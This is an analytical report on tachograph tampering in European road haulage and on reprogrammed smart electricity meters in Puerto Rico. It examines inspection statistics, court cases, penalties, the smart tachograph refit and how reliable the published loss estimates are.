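Bert van Voorthuizen, an ILT inspector quoted in Trans.INFO's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*, compares the inspections to hide and seek. When inspectors discover the latest method, the share of checks that find manipulation rises to around 30%. It then drops, which the inspectors take as a sign that somebody has invented a new method. The share rises again once they work out how the new method works.

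A fall from 30% to 5% could well happen even if the number of cheats never changed. Inspectors would then be finding a sixth as many cases as before, which is plausible if most officers had never seen the new method.

ILT had been finding fewer breaches of the driving and rest rules, and it suggested that fraud it could hardly detect might be the reason. A well-altered tachograph hides the tampering and records illegal driving as rest, so the driver's excess hours are missing from the statistics and the truck counts as having passed inspection.

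This account can explain almost any result, since a high hit rate would mean a lot of tampering and a low one would mean that the tampering is well hidden. ILT presented concealment only as a possible explanation, and better compliance could also have reduced the count. The best evidence for concealment would be a rebound in the count after inspectors learn to recognise a new method, with no change in how they choose trucks. Van Voorthuizen describes such rebounds but gives no dates or numbers of trucks, so it isn't possible to tell how much of each one came from better selection.

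Some checks work without an officer noticing something odd at the roadside. In 2019 ILT began comparing tachograph data with other information it held about the same carriers. ILT's work with a truck manufacturer led to another check. The minister told Jetten and colleagues that the manufacturer had instructed all its European workshops to look, during routine maintenance, for devices that disrupt tachographs. Trucks come in for maintenance whether or not they look suspicious, so the results would be closer to a random sample than roadside results are. They would still understate tampering if cheats took their trucks elsewhere.

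### The claim that 30 to 50% are manipulated

The highest Dutch estimate is much less solid than the inspection figures. Trans.INFO's *Dutch transport inspectorate* reports that 30% to 50% of the digital tachographs used in the Netherlands are manipulated. The article is undated but probably appeared by spring 2021. It takes the claim from Nieuwsblad Transport, a Dutch trade paper, which attributed it to ILT. It names only one official, ILT programme manager Frank Schouwaert, who admitted that inspectors were behind the cheats.

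Trans.INFO gives no sample, number of inspected trucks or method of estimation. The lower end of the range, 30%, equals the highest hit rate that ILT had reported. Somebody may have taken that figure from targeted checks and added an allowance for tampering that inspectors miss, without correcting for the higher rate of tampering expected among targeted trucks. That is a guess, but nothing in the article rules it out.

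The official's claim of 30 to 50% is possible. If 30% of the 222 trucks in Zeeland had manipulated tachographs, the inspectors found about one case in six, and at 50% they found one in ten. Inspectors who could hardly detect the newer methods might miss that many. But the claim is much higher than the 2017 estimate of "perhaps thousands" of vehicles with altered software. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 trucks, the later claim would mean 30,000 to 50,000. It is best treated as an official's impression, not a measured prevalence.

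### One supplier and thousands of trucks

An investigation of one supplier exposed far more manipulated tachographs than the roadside checks above, which found ten or eleven at a time. In his interview with PlutonLogistics, Martin describes a criminal organisation based in Poland that supplied altered software for first-generation digital tachographs. He dates the software to 2016. A Belgian investigation, with help from the Netherlands, Germany and Poland, led to arrests and stopped the group in 2020. Police forces then detected thousands of affected trucks across Europe, with several cases in every EU member state. Drivers and companies received heavy fines and orders to install a new, legal tachograph.

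Martin does not give an exact count or explain how officers identified the trucks. His account is still the best evidence that software tampering was widespread, because it doesn't depend on a percentage from a few targeted checks. By his dates, the group was in business for about four years, and many of those trucks must have passed ordinary inspections during that time.

The minister's November 2019 letter to the Tweede Kamer may describe the Dutch side of this work. She wrote that ILT's detectives were investigating suspected Dutch service providers of an international criminal organisation, and that the prosecutor had made the firm involved replace and recalibrate all its equipment. Belgium was running a criminal investigation into software manipulation, and the two countries were exchanging information. She did not name the organisation, so it may not be the one Martin describes.

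Another Belgian supplier case began by chance in spring 2016, when police stopped a Mercedes and found equipment and software for manipulating tachographs. The two men inside were on their way to a transport company. At least three more Belgian carriers used their products between 2016 and 2018, according to Trans.INFO's *Two years in prison and multimillion confiscation for tachograph tampering*. Nearly ten years after the stop, a court in Veurne sentenced each man to two years in prison and a €160,000 fine. Prosecutors also seized $2.2 million and €1 million in proceeds.

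Judging by the amounts, the men seem to have had far more customers than the court could name. ILT's inspectors say an alteration usually costs around €3,000, so the €1 million alone would represent more than 300 alterations. Trans.INFO does not connect this case with the group in Poland.

Suppliers are a good target because there are few of them and each one serves many hauliers. Their records may also lead police to trucks that no roadside check would pick out. ILT's inspectors have tried an easier way to target suppliers, by getting online shops that sell altered tachographs taken offline or at least disrupted. Trans.INFO quotes an inspector as saying that this took little effort and worked very well, "at least in the short term".

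### Penalties up to 2026

ILT complained in 2018 that the penalties were too low compared with the profit from manipulation. The maximum fine in a Dutch transport inspection was €4,400 at the time, and the government raised it to just over €10,000 at the end of 2019.

In a later case, inspectors on the A15 motorway noticed suspicious tachograph results and sent the truck to a garage, which found a second signal source that the driver controlled from his phone. In Trans.INFO's *ILT denies claims it is too soft on haulage cheats*, van Voorthuizen lists the firm's fines as €10,375 for manipulating the tachograph, €4,400 for tampering with the device, and smaller amounts for a speed limiter set at 100 km/h and for ignoring an overtaking ban. The driver paid a separate fine of €1,500. In May 2021, a driver near Bodegraven admitted at once that he was using a magnet on his employer's orders. He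 was also fined €1,500, but his employer paid only €4,400, according to Trans.INFO's *Trucker fined €1500 after immediately indicating he had used a magnet*.

ILT imposes these fines under administrative law and can't seize a truck. In November 2019 the minister was still examining whether inspectors could legally publish a list of serious offenders or temporarily hold a truck and its cargo. She expected such measures to have a large effect because they would make customers less willing to hire a carrier that cheats. Dutch prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. Trans.INFO's *7 occasions drivers paid the price for tachograph manipulation in 2020* describes a Rotterdam case from that year in which investigators found altered tachographs and tampering equipment at a company. The case ended in a €20,000 fine, a suspended six-month prison sentence and 240 hours of community service.

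German law covers the gap that ILT had complained about. A company can be fined up to €15,000 for having a manipulation device installed, even if nobody has used it, and €30,000 for a repeat offence, according to Martin. The police therefore don't have to catch the truck while the device is switched on. A driver who uses the device commits a crime. The German fines from 2020 that Trans.INFO reported were mostly in the same range as the company fines. One employer was fined €15,000 and its two drivers €1,500 each, while three other drivers were fined between €10,000 and €18,900.

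In January 2020 Spain's Supreme Court found a driver who had used a magnet on his tachograph guilty of falsifying documents, and he received six months in prison and a fine of €1,080. Trans.INFO's *Lorry ‘rested’ while driving* reports that the offence now carries six months to three years, and describes a recent case near Santiago de Compostela. Officers there stopped a moving truck whose tachograph was recording rest, and found a magnet. They reported both the driver and the company's manager. To convict the manager, prosecutors must prove that he took part in the manipulation, ordered it or knowingly allowed it. The driver is much easier to convict because he was in the cab. Poland's penal code allows longer sentences, with a range of three months to five years for interfering with a tachograph's measurements.

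Delays can lead to lighter penalties. The court in Veurne said it could have imposed harsher penalties if less time had passed since the offences. Dutch judges cut a €1,500 fine to €1,350 because the case had overrun a reasonable time limit by about seven months. The driver, who had used his employer's card in October 2023, can still appeal, according to Libertatea's *Un șofer de TIR va plăti 1.350 de euro amendă*.

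The fines are much heavier than those listed in the Commission's 2009 comparison for countries such as Malta and Lithuania, and in the Netherlands firms now pay a larger share of them. Whether they are heavy enough to deter tampering depends on how often inspectors catch it.

### What a €15,000 fine requires

Here is an illustration, in which the alteration cost comes from ILT's inspectors, the fine matches Germany's maximum for a first offence, and the yearly gain is an assumption. A haulier pays €3,000 to have a tachograph altered and earns an extra €10,000 in the first year from longer driving hours. If caught, the firm pays €15,000. Tampering stops paying when the expected fine exceeds the net gain:

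chance of being caught × €15,000 > €10,000 − €3,000

The chance of being caught must therefore exceed 7,000 ÷ 15,000, or about 47% a year. With the same cost and gain, other fines lead to very different thresholds:

| Fine | Basis | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €4,400 | Dutch maximum until the end of 2019 | None is high enough |
| €10,375 | Dutch fine for manipulation in the A15 case | 67% |
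| €15,000 | German maximum, first offence | 47% |
| €30,000 | German repeat offence | 23% |

At the old Dutch maximum fine, a haulier certain to be caught once a year would still have gained €2,600 from tampering. At the level of the two tachograph fines in the A15 case, which total €14,775, tampering loses money once the yearly chance of being caught exceeds about 47%.

If inspectors check a truck once a year and detect one in four altered tachographs, a cheat has a 25% chance of being caught each year, about half the chance needed for a €15,000 fine to deter tampering. In Belgium, the number of checks fell from 29,190 in 2015 to 20,456 in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Sharp increase in driving offences over 2025* (2026), so the chance of being stopped there has probably fallen too.

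The calculation leaves out factors that move the threshold in both directions. In the second year the haulier has already paid for the alteration, which raises the threshold at €15,000 to 67%. A firm that gets caught also has to buy a new tachograph and may miss a delivery or lose a customer. If that adds €5,000 to the cost of being caught, the first-year threshold falls to 35%. A driver who faces prison won't weigh the decision in these terms, though he may have less say in it than his employer.

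### Before and after the heavier fines

None of the figures shows that heavier penalties reduced tampering. The Netherlands raised penalties at the end of 2019, but there are no comparable hit rates from before and after the increase. Inspectors still quoted the same range of 5 to 30% in an interview after ILT had started its digital work in 2019, and a range that wide could hide a large change in either direction. ILT's annual report for 2025 counts 117 fines and warnings from remote tachograph readings, for reasons such as missing driver cards and overdue calibrations, but its account of truck enforcement gives no tampering rate.

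The European figures rose soon after the penalties did. In February 2021 ROADPOL's members found 796 manipulations in 240,924 trucks and 88,505 buses. That is 0.24% of all the vehicles, compared with 0.16% of the trucks four months earlier. ROADPOL concluded that manipulation was rising, which may be right, but police forces had also just broken up a major supplier and learned what its software looked like, which would have raised the count even if tampering was falling. Trans.INFO's *Roadpol* gives a figure of about 6% of drivers for a later operation, but this combines tachograph fraud with ordinary breaches of the rest rules, so it does not show whether tampering was rising.

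Belgian inspectors recorded 75% more driving and rest-time offences in 2025 than in 2015, even though they carried out fewer checks. Offences per check rose from about 0.13 to 0.33. These offences are breaches of the hours rules rather than tampering, and inspectors may have become better at choosing which trucks to check. Still, the figures are no evidence that heavier penalties were working.

ROADPOL collects central statistics only during three weeks of checks a year, so even the police can't easily follow tampering over time. Martin still believes the number of manipulated tachographs has fallen significantly. He attributes this to the compulsory replacement of older tachographs, which took altered units off the road without anyone having to detect them.

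## The smart tachograph and the compulsory refit of trucks

The second generation of the digital tachograph, which the European Union calls the smart tachograph, replaced the older units. Its first version became compulsory in newly registered vehicles on 15 June 2019, and its second on 21 August 2023. Trucks that cross borders then had to change to the second version even if they already had a working tachograph. The Commission had ruled out such a retrofit when the first digital units appeared.

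### What the second generation added

The most important new part is a satellite receiver, which provides the second source of motion data that new units have needed since 2012 as a defence against magnets. The receiver sits in a secure box, according to the *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, a guide for inspectors that CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants wrote for the Commission. If the receiver is separate from the vehicle unit, the design also secures the link between them.

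The receiver also supplies positions, which restores some of the location evidence officers lost when digital units replaced paper charts. Version 1 stores the truck's position at the start and end of the day and after every three hours of driving. Version 2 also records every border crossing automatically, and the truck's position whenever the driver reports loading or unloading.

Stored positions can reveal cheating by a driver who has not tampered with the device. Heute's *Polizei deckt bei Lenker-Kontrolle 130 Verstöße auf* describes a case on the Inntal motorway in Austria in which police noticed inconsistencies in a truck's satellite data. The driver then handed over another person's driver card and admitted using it to hide breaches of the hours rules. The two drivers' cards together revealed 128 offences.

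A tachograph still can't check everything a driver enters. krone.at's *Truck Driver Also Posed as His Own Passenger* reports an Austrian case in which a driver in a two-person crew allegedly took out his card when his driving time ran out and rode on as a passenger. Police say he later put the card back into the smart tachograph and entered the time as rest. They counted 58 offences over 56 days. Until the end of 2024, officers could request only the previous 28 days of records, so they would probably have found about half as many.

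Version 2 can also check that the satellite signal is genuine, which is one of its main defences. The check uses an authentication service from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, but the service was not yet operational in August 2023. The first version 2 units were therefore sold without the check, and hauliers who refitted early may need a workshop visit to add it.

The new cryptography is stronger, but first-generation driver cards still work in smart tachographs, so drivers can keep using them for years after the truck gets a new unit. First-generation workshop cards, however, can't calibrate a smart tachograph. Smart tachographs also partly prevent the use of duplicate cards, because once a driver inserts a newer card, that tachograph treats the driver's older one as invalid.

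Seals on smart tachographs must now meet a European standard, EN 16882, and carry a logo showing independent certification. Until 28 February 2022, seal makers could certify their own products. Workshops replace seals at least every two years, so the last self-certified ones should have disappeared from smart tachographs by early 2024. The standard is not compulsory on older tachographs. Officers who suspect manipulation may break a seal to look behind it if they document the removal. This lets them check behind seals at night, when workshops are closed, though taking a unit apart still requires a technician.

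### A radio query that only selects trucks

Both versions contain a short-range radio, because officers have time to examine only a small share of passing trucks. An officer with a reader and a control card can query the tachograph while the truck is moving. Much of the reply is yes-or-no answers, such as whether someone has driven without a valid card or whether the two sources of motion data have conflicted. It also gives the number of recent power interruptions and details of the last two calibrations. Each event stays in the reply for ten days. Version 2 adds driving times, so an officer can also see a possible breach of the hours rules.

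A suspicious reply does not prove an offence. A power interruption could come from tampering or from a mechanic disconnecting the battery. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants call the radio a preselection tool and tell officers to verify the information in a roadside inspection.

A clean reply proves just as little. The vehicle unit compiles it from its own records, so an altered unit could send a clean reply from a truck whose driver should have stopped hours ago. A borrowed card can also look valid. Martin, the Belgian police specialist, told PlutonLogistics that the remote query has no disadvantages, but that officers may still stop a truck with a clean reply if they have other grounds. This matters because if officers stopped only trucks with suspicious replies, anyone who could tamper without triggering a warning would be safer than before.

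### Three deadlines

The refit applied only to vehicles used in international transport, in three stages:

| Vehicle | Previous equipment | Deadline for version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck or coach | Paper or first-generation digital tachograph | 31 December 2024 |
| Truck or coach | Smart tachograph, version 1 | 18 August 2025 |
| Goods van of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes | Usually none | 1 July 2026 |

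The second deadline was awkward for owners of fairly new trucks. A truck that entered service in early August 2023 could have a factory-fitted version 1 unit, which its owner had to replace within about two years. If a version 1 unit broke down before the deadline, the replacement had to be version 2.

A missed refit is much easier to detect than tampering, because an officer can read the tachograph's generation and version from a printout or the manufacturer's label. Missed refits are harder to count from an office, because whether a vehicle needs version 2 depends on where it travels, which a registration database doesn't record.

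The same approved workshops that inspect tachographs every two years also had to do the refits, so queues were likely. According to the Commission's figures from around 2011, about 9,000 workshops served six million vehicles, which works out to roughly 28 periodic inspections per workshop each month. If a refit covered one million trucks (an invented number) and half the owners waited until the last month, each workshop would have about 56 extra installations that month, tripling its usual workload.

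trans.info's *Germany fines first vans without smart tachographs after new rules take effect* (2026) reports backlogs. One Polish operator had version 2 fitted early to avoid them. German officers then found that the driver wasn't using a driver card, which EU rules did not yet require for his vehicle. They held that a tachograph must be used once it is installed, and the check ended with a €250 fine. Such a fine gives other operators a reason to wait until the deadline, which makes the backlogs worse.

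German officers gave vans no grace period. In an operation on the A7 motorway less than a week after the July deadline, they found three vans without tachographs among the 26 vehicles they checked. They fined the drivers and did not let the vans continue. One operation is weak evidence of practice in other countries, or of how many vans had missed the deadline. Auto24's *Треть автоперевозчиков рискуют получить штрафы из-за новых правил ЕС* (2026) reported in July that a third of the vans in international haulage were not ready. That is plausible for vehicles that had never needed a tachograph, but it is a press figure and can't be applied to trucks, whose owners had faced tachograph inspections for years.

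Hauliers paid for the refit. trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?* lists tachographs among the biggest items that fleets have had to buy under the EU's recent road transport reforms, but doesn't give a price per truck.

### Did the refit remove altered tachographs?

Martin's claim that the refit greatly reduced the number of manipulated tachographs is plausible, because replacing a truck's vehicle unit also removes any altered software in it. No other event in the tachograph's history would have removed so many altered units at once.

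The effect is limited because trucks that never leave their own country could keep their old units, along with any alterations. Suppose again that 5,000 trucks in a fleet of 100,000 have altered tachographs. If 40% of the fleet works internationally and tampering is equally common in both groups, the refit removes 2,000 altered units and leaves 3,000. If hauliers then pay to have a quarter of the 2,000 replacements altered, the total rises to 3,500. They would choose and pay the approved workshops themselves, as the Dutch owner of the five altered units did.

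Testing the claim would require hit rates from similar checks before and after the refit, broken down by tachograph generation. The newest EU-wide statistics end in 2022, two years before the first deadline. Martin is well placed to notice a change in what officers find, but his statement is an expert's judgement.

He also says that police have found hardware manipulation in smart tachographs, and that driving without a card or with someone else's is still very common among drivers who have these devices. His account is the most direct evidence that the second generation did not end tampering.

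trans.info's *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine* describes a truck that German police and transport inspectors stopped less than two weeks after its owner first registered it. They found irregularities in the driver's hours, measured the control unit's power consumption, and concluded that the unit was no longer in its original condition. A workshop confirmed the manipulation. A search of the cab turned up a hidden switch, and a test drive showed that the switch made the tachograph record rest while the truck was moving. It also disabled the anti-lock brakes and stability control, because the truck's systems registered the truck as stationary.

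The Turkish haulier denied the allegations, although police said they had caught the same company with an identical manipulation in July. The inspectors imposed a €30,000 penalty and kept the truck off the road until the altered parts were removed. Because the haulier was from outside the EU, the EU's dates for new registrations don't show which generation of tachograph the truck had, and trans.info does not specify. So the case shows that someone can tamper with a tachograph within days of a truck entering service, but not necessarily that anyone defeated a version 2 unit.

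A Hungarian case from June 2026 is more informative about the refit. Officers at a weighing station searched a Latvian truck after finding it overweight. Vezess' *Nem akármit találtak a NAV-osok egy kamionban* (2026) reports that they discovered added wiring and a switch in a dashboard compartment. On a test drive around the car park, the speedometer showed the true speed while the tachograph recorded rest. A Latvian truck working in Hungary should have had a version 2 tachograph by August 2025, so either the haulier had missed the deadline by ten months or somebody had manipulated a version 2 unit. Vezess mentions no offence for an outdated tachograph, which suggests manipulation of a version 2 unit but doesn't prove it. The fines came to 740,000 forints, roughly €2,000, and the haulier paid the same day.

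Other recent cases are hard to use because the reports leave out the type of tachograph. iDNES.cz's *Policie vybírala u cizích řidičů kamionů mastné kauce pro různá porušení předpisů* reports that Czech police took a deposit of 200,000 koruna from a North Macedonian haulier and described deliberate interference as frequent. auto motor und sport's *Lkw rast mit 156 km/h über die A6* reports that German police found a manipulated tachograph in a truck after a motorist reported it for speeding. The tachograph had still recorded a speed of 156 km/h.

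The German and Hungarian cases involved switches and wiring, which officers can find by searching a cab. This may mean the refit pushed cheats back from software to hardware. But altered software is much harder to find, so most discovered cases would involve switches even if altered software had become common in the new units.

### Security updates after type approval

In 2026, the authorities ordered software updates for version 2 units that had already passed type approval. Under EU law, a national type-approval authority must inform the Commission when a security vulnerability in a tachograph requires action. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* lists one affected model from Continental and one from Stoneridge. Their approval numbers have the prefixes for Germany and Sweden respectively, so those countries' authorities presumably issued the orders.

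The updates became mandatory on 15 July for Continental's DTCO 1381 4.1 and on 1 September for several revisions of Stoneridge's SE5000-8.1. The list includes the vulnerable software versions but not what an attacker could do with them, so we can't judge how serious the weaknesses were. They could have been anything from theoretical flaws to ones that somebody was already exploiting.

A truck already in service does not need the update until its next periodic inspection, which may be up to two years away. A Continental unit that passed its inspection on 14 July 2026 can run the vulnerable software until July 2028. If inspections are spread evenly over the two years, three quarters of the affected units will still have the old software after six months, and half after a year. Some will get the update sooner, because other events, such as a change of tyre size, also require a calibration.

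The delay avoids special workshop visits, which is reasonable so soon after a refit that had already caused backlogs. But it also means that thousands of trucks may still be using vulnerable versions long after the authorities publicly identified those versions, and a haulier who wants to exploit the flaw has no reason to bring a truck in early.

Hauliers have objected mainly to the cost. Two manufacturers, Stoneridge and Aumovio (formerly Continental's tachograph business), supply almost the whole European market, according to the international road transport union, IRU (2026). Stoneridge is paying for its updates, while Aumovio requires hauliers to buy a voucher. IRU argues that operators bought approved equipment in good faith, and that phone makers normally fix security flaws at their own expense. It adds that Stoneridge's decision shows that charging customers is a choice.

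The Polish association TLP went further, according to trans.info, and demanded free updates, refunds for hauliers who had already paid, and compensation for the extra workshop labour. It has given its members a form for recording the charges and says it is ready to take further legal steps.

The disagreement is over whether a flaw discovered after approval is a product defect or a new requirement. Aumovio could argue that its tachograph met the specification when it passed type approval, much as one manufacturer did when asked about magnets in 2010. TLP replies that hauliers paid for a device that complied with the law, and that an unpatched unit will soon stop complying. Whoever is right, a fee gives even honest hauliers a reason to wait for the inspection.

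### The newest EU-wide roadside figures

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) covers checks in 2021 and 2022. A companion document, the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), gives the share of roadside offences that involved misuse or manipulation of the tachograph. The last two rows of this table are calculations from those figures:

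| | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles checked at the roadside | 4.11 million | 3.56 million |
| Roadside offences of all kinds | 1.36 million | 1.53 million |
| Share involving misuse or manipulation | 4% | 6% |
| Implied number of such offences | 54,000 | 92,000 |
| Such offences per 100 vehicles checked | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The rate appears to have doubled, but the percentages are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.4. Like the figures for 2007 and 2008, these are counts of offences and include misuse, so they do not show that 2.6% of the vehicles had manipulated tachographs. The Brussels Times reports that Belgian inspectors recorded an average of 4.2 offences of all kinds for each vehicle they found in breach in 2025.

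National figures depend heavily on how countries check and report. Misuse and manipulation made up 35% of roadside offences in the Netherlands and 39% in Malta, against 6% across the EU. The Maltese figure comes from 22 vehicles. The Dutch found few roadside offences overall, so their high share may reflect inspectors who concentrate on tachograph fraud. In Slovenia, roadside offences per 100 working days checked rose from 2.69 to 44.67 between the two periods, which is hard to explain by a change in driving.

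Meanwhile, the number of officers trained in digital tachograph analysis fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices for reading tachographs fell from about 13,000 to 8,336. Fewer trained officers would normally find less tampering, so the higher rate could mean either that tampering increased or that officers got better at choosing which trucks to check.

The figures are almost useless for assessing smart tachographs. Only 2% of the vehicles checked were recorded as having one, and even that number is unreliable. Belgium reported 20% and Finland 13%, while Denmark, Spain and Portugal reported none, and France reported 36 vehicles out of nearly 195,000. Smart tachographs had been compulsory in new vehicles since June 2019, so French officers must have checked far more than 36 in two years. Some countries probably counted them as ordinary digital tachographs.

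A new reporting form should help a little. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026), countries will report the use of an outdated tachograph separately from manipulation. They will also report how many checks found no offence, how many were triggered by a firm's risk rating, and how many remote readers their officers have. The form first covers 2027 and 2028, with national reports due in September 2029. The form still groups both versions of the smart tachograph together and does not break down offences by type of tachograph, so it won't show whether drivers and hauliers manipulate version 2 less often than the units it replaced.

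## Reprogrammed electricity meters in Puerto Rico

In 2009, an electric utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI for help with widespread power theft, which it suspected was linked to its new smart meters. The FBI concluded that people with inside knowledge were reprogramming the meters for cash. The reprogramming left no mark on the outside of the meters, as with the software-altered tachographs in the Netherlands and Belgium.

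Some of the suspects in Puerto Rico worked for the utility. This weakens the argument that electricity meters should be harder to tamper with than a haulier's tachograph because a utility employs its own technicians and has its own money at stake.

### How a smart meter works

An electricity meter measures the voltage and current supplied to a building. Multiplying them gives the power, and adding up the power over time gives the energy, which the utility bills in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A heater that draws 10 amperes at 240 volts uses 2.4 kilowatts, so it adds 2.4 kWh to the bill every hour. In a digital meter, a processor does this calculation using settings that convert the sensors' signals into units of energy. If those settings are wrong, the total is wrong even when the sensors work correctly.

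A smart meter also stores its readings and sends them to the utility. It can record when the customer uses electricity, so that the utility can charge more at busy times, and some models can cut off the supply on command. The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), the island's government-owned utility, explained in a set of slides that its readings travel over the power lines and then through modems, optical fibre or other links to a central system.

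Some of these meters were electromechanical, with an added communication module. URS's *Fortieth Annual Report on the Electric Property* (2013), an engineering firm's yearly review of PREPA, says that the utility started with these and moved to rugged digital meters over about ten years. The reprogramming that the FBI described presumably affected the digital ones.

Before meters were read remotely, an employee visited regularly to read them and could notice a broken seal, a magnet on the case or a wire running around the meter. A commenter on Schneier's blog post about the case, *Smart Meter Hacks* (2012), suggested that the end of these visits mattered more than the design of the meters. This explains the use of magnets well, since the FBI found that some customers attached them at night, when the air conditioning was on, and removed them during working hours in case a technician came.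 It explains reprogramming less well, because a visitor would have seen an intact meter and, at most, might have wondered why a house with several air conditioners used so little electricity.

### The FBI bulletin of May 2010

The FBI sent its findings in a bulletin to selected people in the industry and law enforcement in May 2010. The public learned of them two years later from KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, who had obtained the bulletin and quoted parts of it. The FBI did not name the utility, but Krebs identified it as PREPA because no other power company in Puerto Rico was nearly large enough. PREPA did not respond to his questions.

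Citing confidential sources, the FBI said it believed that former employees of the meter's manufacturer and employees of the utility were altering meters and training others to do the same. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a home and about $3,000 for a business. They gained access through a service interface that technicians use to diagnose faults and changed the settings for recording consumption.

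An altered meter typically cut the bill by 50 to 75% but still reported some consumption every month, so it appeared to be working normally. The utility found that about 10% of the meters it checked had been altered. The FBI estimated that the losses could reach $400 million a year.

In Greentech Media's *FBI Finds Smart Meter Hacking Surprisingly Easy*, Jacob Kitchel of Industrial Defender, a grid security company, said that tampering was an old problem for utilities, but that malicious changes are harder to detect when made through a method the manufacturer approved. The suspects didn't have to break anything, because the meter accepted a technician's changes whether or not the technician was honest.

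Outsiders might also have been able to reprogram the meters. The FBI thought a moderate knowledge of computers was enough, and two security analysts, Tom Liston and Don Weber, told KrebsOnSecurity that many smart meters did little to protect the credentials needed to change their settings. They had planned to demonstrate this at a conference in early 2012, but withdrew at the request of several vendors and utilities.

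### How quickly an altered meter paid for itself

Electricity in Puerto Rico cost about 21 cents per kWh in 2009, roughly twice the mainland average, according to Greentech Media. A household that used 800 kWh a month (an assumption) would have owed:

800 kWh × $0.21 = $168 a month

Cutting a monthly bill of about $168 by 50 to 75% saves $84 to $126 a month. The alteration costs $300 to $1,000, so it pays for itself in about 2.4 months at best ($300 ÷ $126) and about 12 months at worst ($1,000 ÷ $84).

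Most homes used less than 800 kWh a month. *Darkness Visible* (Marxuach, 2010), a study for the Center for the New Economy, a Puerto Rican think tank, reports that PREPA sold 6,368 million kWh to 1,324,752 residential customers in fiscal year 2009, or about 400 kWh a month each. At that level, the saving is $42 to $63 a month and the payback takes 5 to 24 months. Altered meters lower the recorded average a little, but the assumed 800 kWh a month still describes a heavy user, such as a family that runs air conditioning all night.

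Businesses had more to gain. Commercial customers made up 8.87% of PREPA's customers and paid it $1,897 million that year, so their average bill was about $1,220 a month. Cutting that by half to three quarters would save $610 to $920 a month, so a $3,000 alteration would pay for itself in three to five months. A few very large customers probably raise the average, and a small shop would have taken longer to recover the money.

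### Where the $400 million may have come from

PREPA's revenue from electricity was $3,986 million in fiscal year 2009, so $400 million is about a tenth of what it billed. Another commenter on Schneier's post doubted the figure because it was so large relative to the utility's income.

The spot check offers one way to test it. Suppose that a share *s* of customers have altered meters, that each alteration hides a share *c* of the bill, and that these customers would otherwise have average bills. Then:

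unbilled revenue = billed revenue × *s* × *c* ÷ (1 − *s* × *c*)

PREPA billed its residential customers $1,374 million. If 10% of homes had altered meters that hid half the bill, the unbilled revenue was 1,374 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or $72 million. If the meters hid three quarters of the bill, it was $111 million. Applying the same rates to all of PREPA's customers, including businesses and factories, gives $210 million to $323 million. To reach $400 million, the customers with altered meters would have to use 20 to 80% more electricity than the average customer. That is possible, since heavy users have the most to gain, but the calculation also assumes that the 10% rate applied to the whole island.

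Krebs's account does not support that assumption, and it does not say how many meters the utility checked or how it chose them. As with the tachograph checks, the 10% figure would be too high if the utility targeted suspicious meters and too low if the checks missed some tampering. It may also include meters that someone altered physically rather than reprogrammed.

Ten percent of homes would be about 132,000 meters. Fifty people who each altered ten meters a day would need 265 working days to alter them all, so a modest network could have done it, though not a handful of former employees.

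The $400 million may have a simpler origin in PREPA's own estimate of the cost of all improperly used or stolen energy. The Legislative Assembly of Puerto Rico cited that estimate in a law against energy theft that it passed in December 2009, five months before the bulletin. The FBI was working with the utility and may well have adopted the total, even though it also covers magnets, illegal connections and wires around the meter.

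According to *Exploring Energy Challenges and Opportunities Facing Puerto Rico* (2016), a staff memo from the House Subcommittee on Energy and Mineral Resources, thieves reportedly took 8% of the electricity that PREPA produced in 2010. At the previous year's output and average price, that comes to about $375 million, which is close to the earlier total.

Losses of all kinds, including energy lost as heat in power lines, rose from 12.2% of output in 2003 to 14.9% in 2009. Marxuach valued the 2009 losses at $699 million. The increase is worth about $129 million at 2009 prices and occurred while PREPA was installing remotely read meters. Meter fraud may not explain the whole increase, because PREPA's average price rose by 71% over those years, which would have encouraged every kind of theft. On the other hand, some customers may have switched from an older method of stealing to a reprogrammed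 meter, which would not have increased losses.

| Estimate | Covers | Value per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FBI, May 2010 | Altered smart meters | Up to $400 million |
| PREPA, cited by the Legislative Assembly | All stolen or misused energy | $400 million |
| 8% of output, from the House subcommittee's memo | All stolen energy | $375 million |
| 10% of all customers, bills cut by 50–75% | Altered meters | $210–323 million |
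| Rise in the loss rate, 2003 to 2009 | Losses of every kind | $129 million |
| 10% of homes, bills cut by 50–75% | Altered meters in homes | $72–111 million |

The $400 million figure is believable as the cost of all electricity theft in Puerto Rico, but it is probably too high for altered smart meters alone, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

### Door-to-door inspections and a $10,000 fine

*Pillos finos* ("Upmarket thieves"), an article in the University of Puerto Rico's newspaper Diálogo, reports that PREPA inspectors visited 1,598 homes in expensive developments around the end of 2009. They found irregularities in 52 of 963 homes at Palmas del Mar and 49 of 635 in the Carolina area, or 6.3% overall. The listed irregularities included magnets, broken seals and wires that bypassed the meter, but no reprogramming. Inspectors looking for physical interference would not have found reprogramming,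 so the result is consistent with the FBI's account but does not confirm it.

At the time, a person who interfered with a meter faced up to six months in prison, a $500 fine, or both. The 800 kWh household saves $500 in four to six months. The law of December 2009 also allowed PREPA to impose an administrative fine of up to $10,000 on the customer and on anyone who helped. An insider would earn $10,000 from 10 to 33 household jobs.

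Once the alteration has paid for itself, the household gains about $1,000 to $1,500 a year. A $10,000 fine outweighs this gain on average if the yearly risk of detection is above 10 to 15%. An average business gains $7,300 to $11,000 a year, so the risk would have to be at least 73%, and if the gain is $11,000, even certain detection would not be enough. These thresholds are lower if the customer must also pay for the stolen electricity.

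Even 10% would require PREPA to visit about 132,000 homes a year, assuming it chose homes at random and detected every altered meter it inspected. That is 83 times as many homes as in the two operations that Diálogo described, which together took about 54 employees. Targeting suspicious accounts would reduce the work, but a reprogrammed meter looks suspicious only if somebody compares its readings with other evidence.

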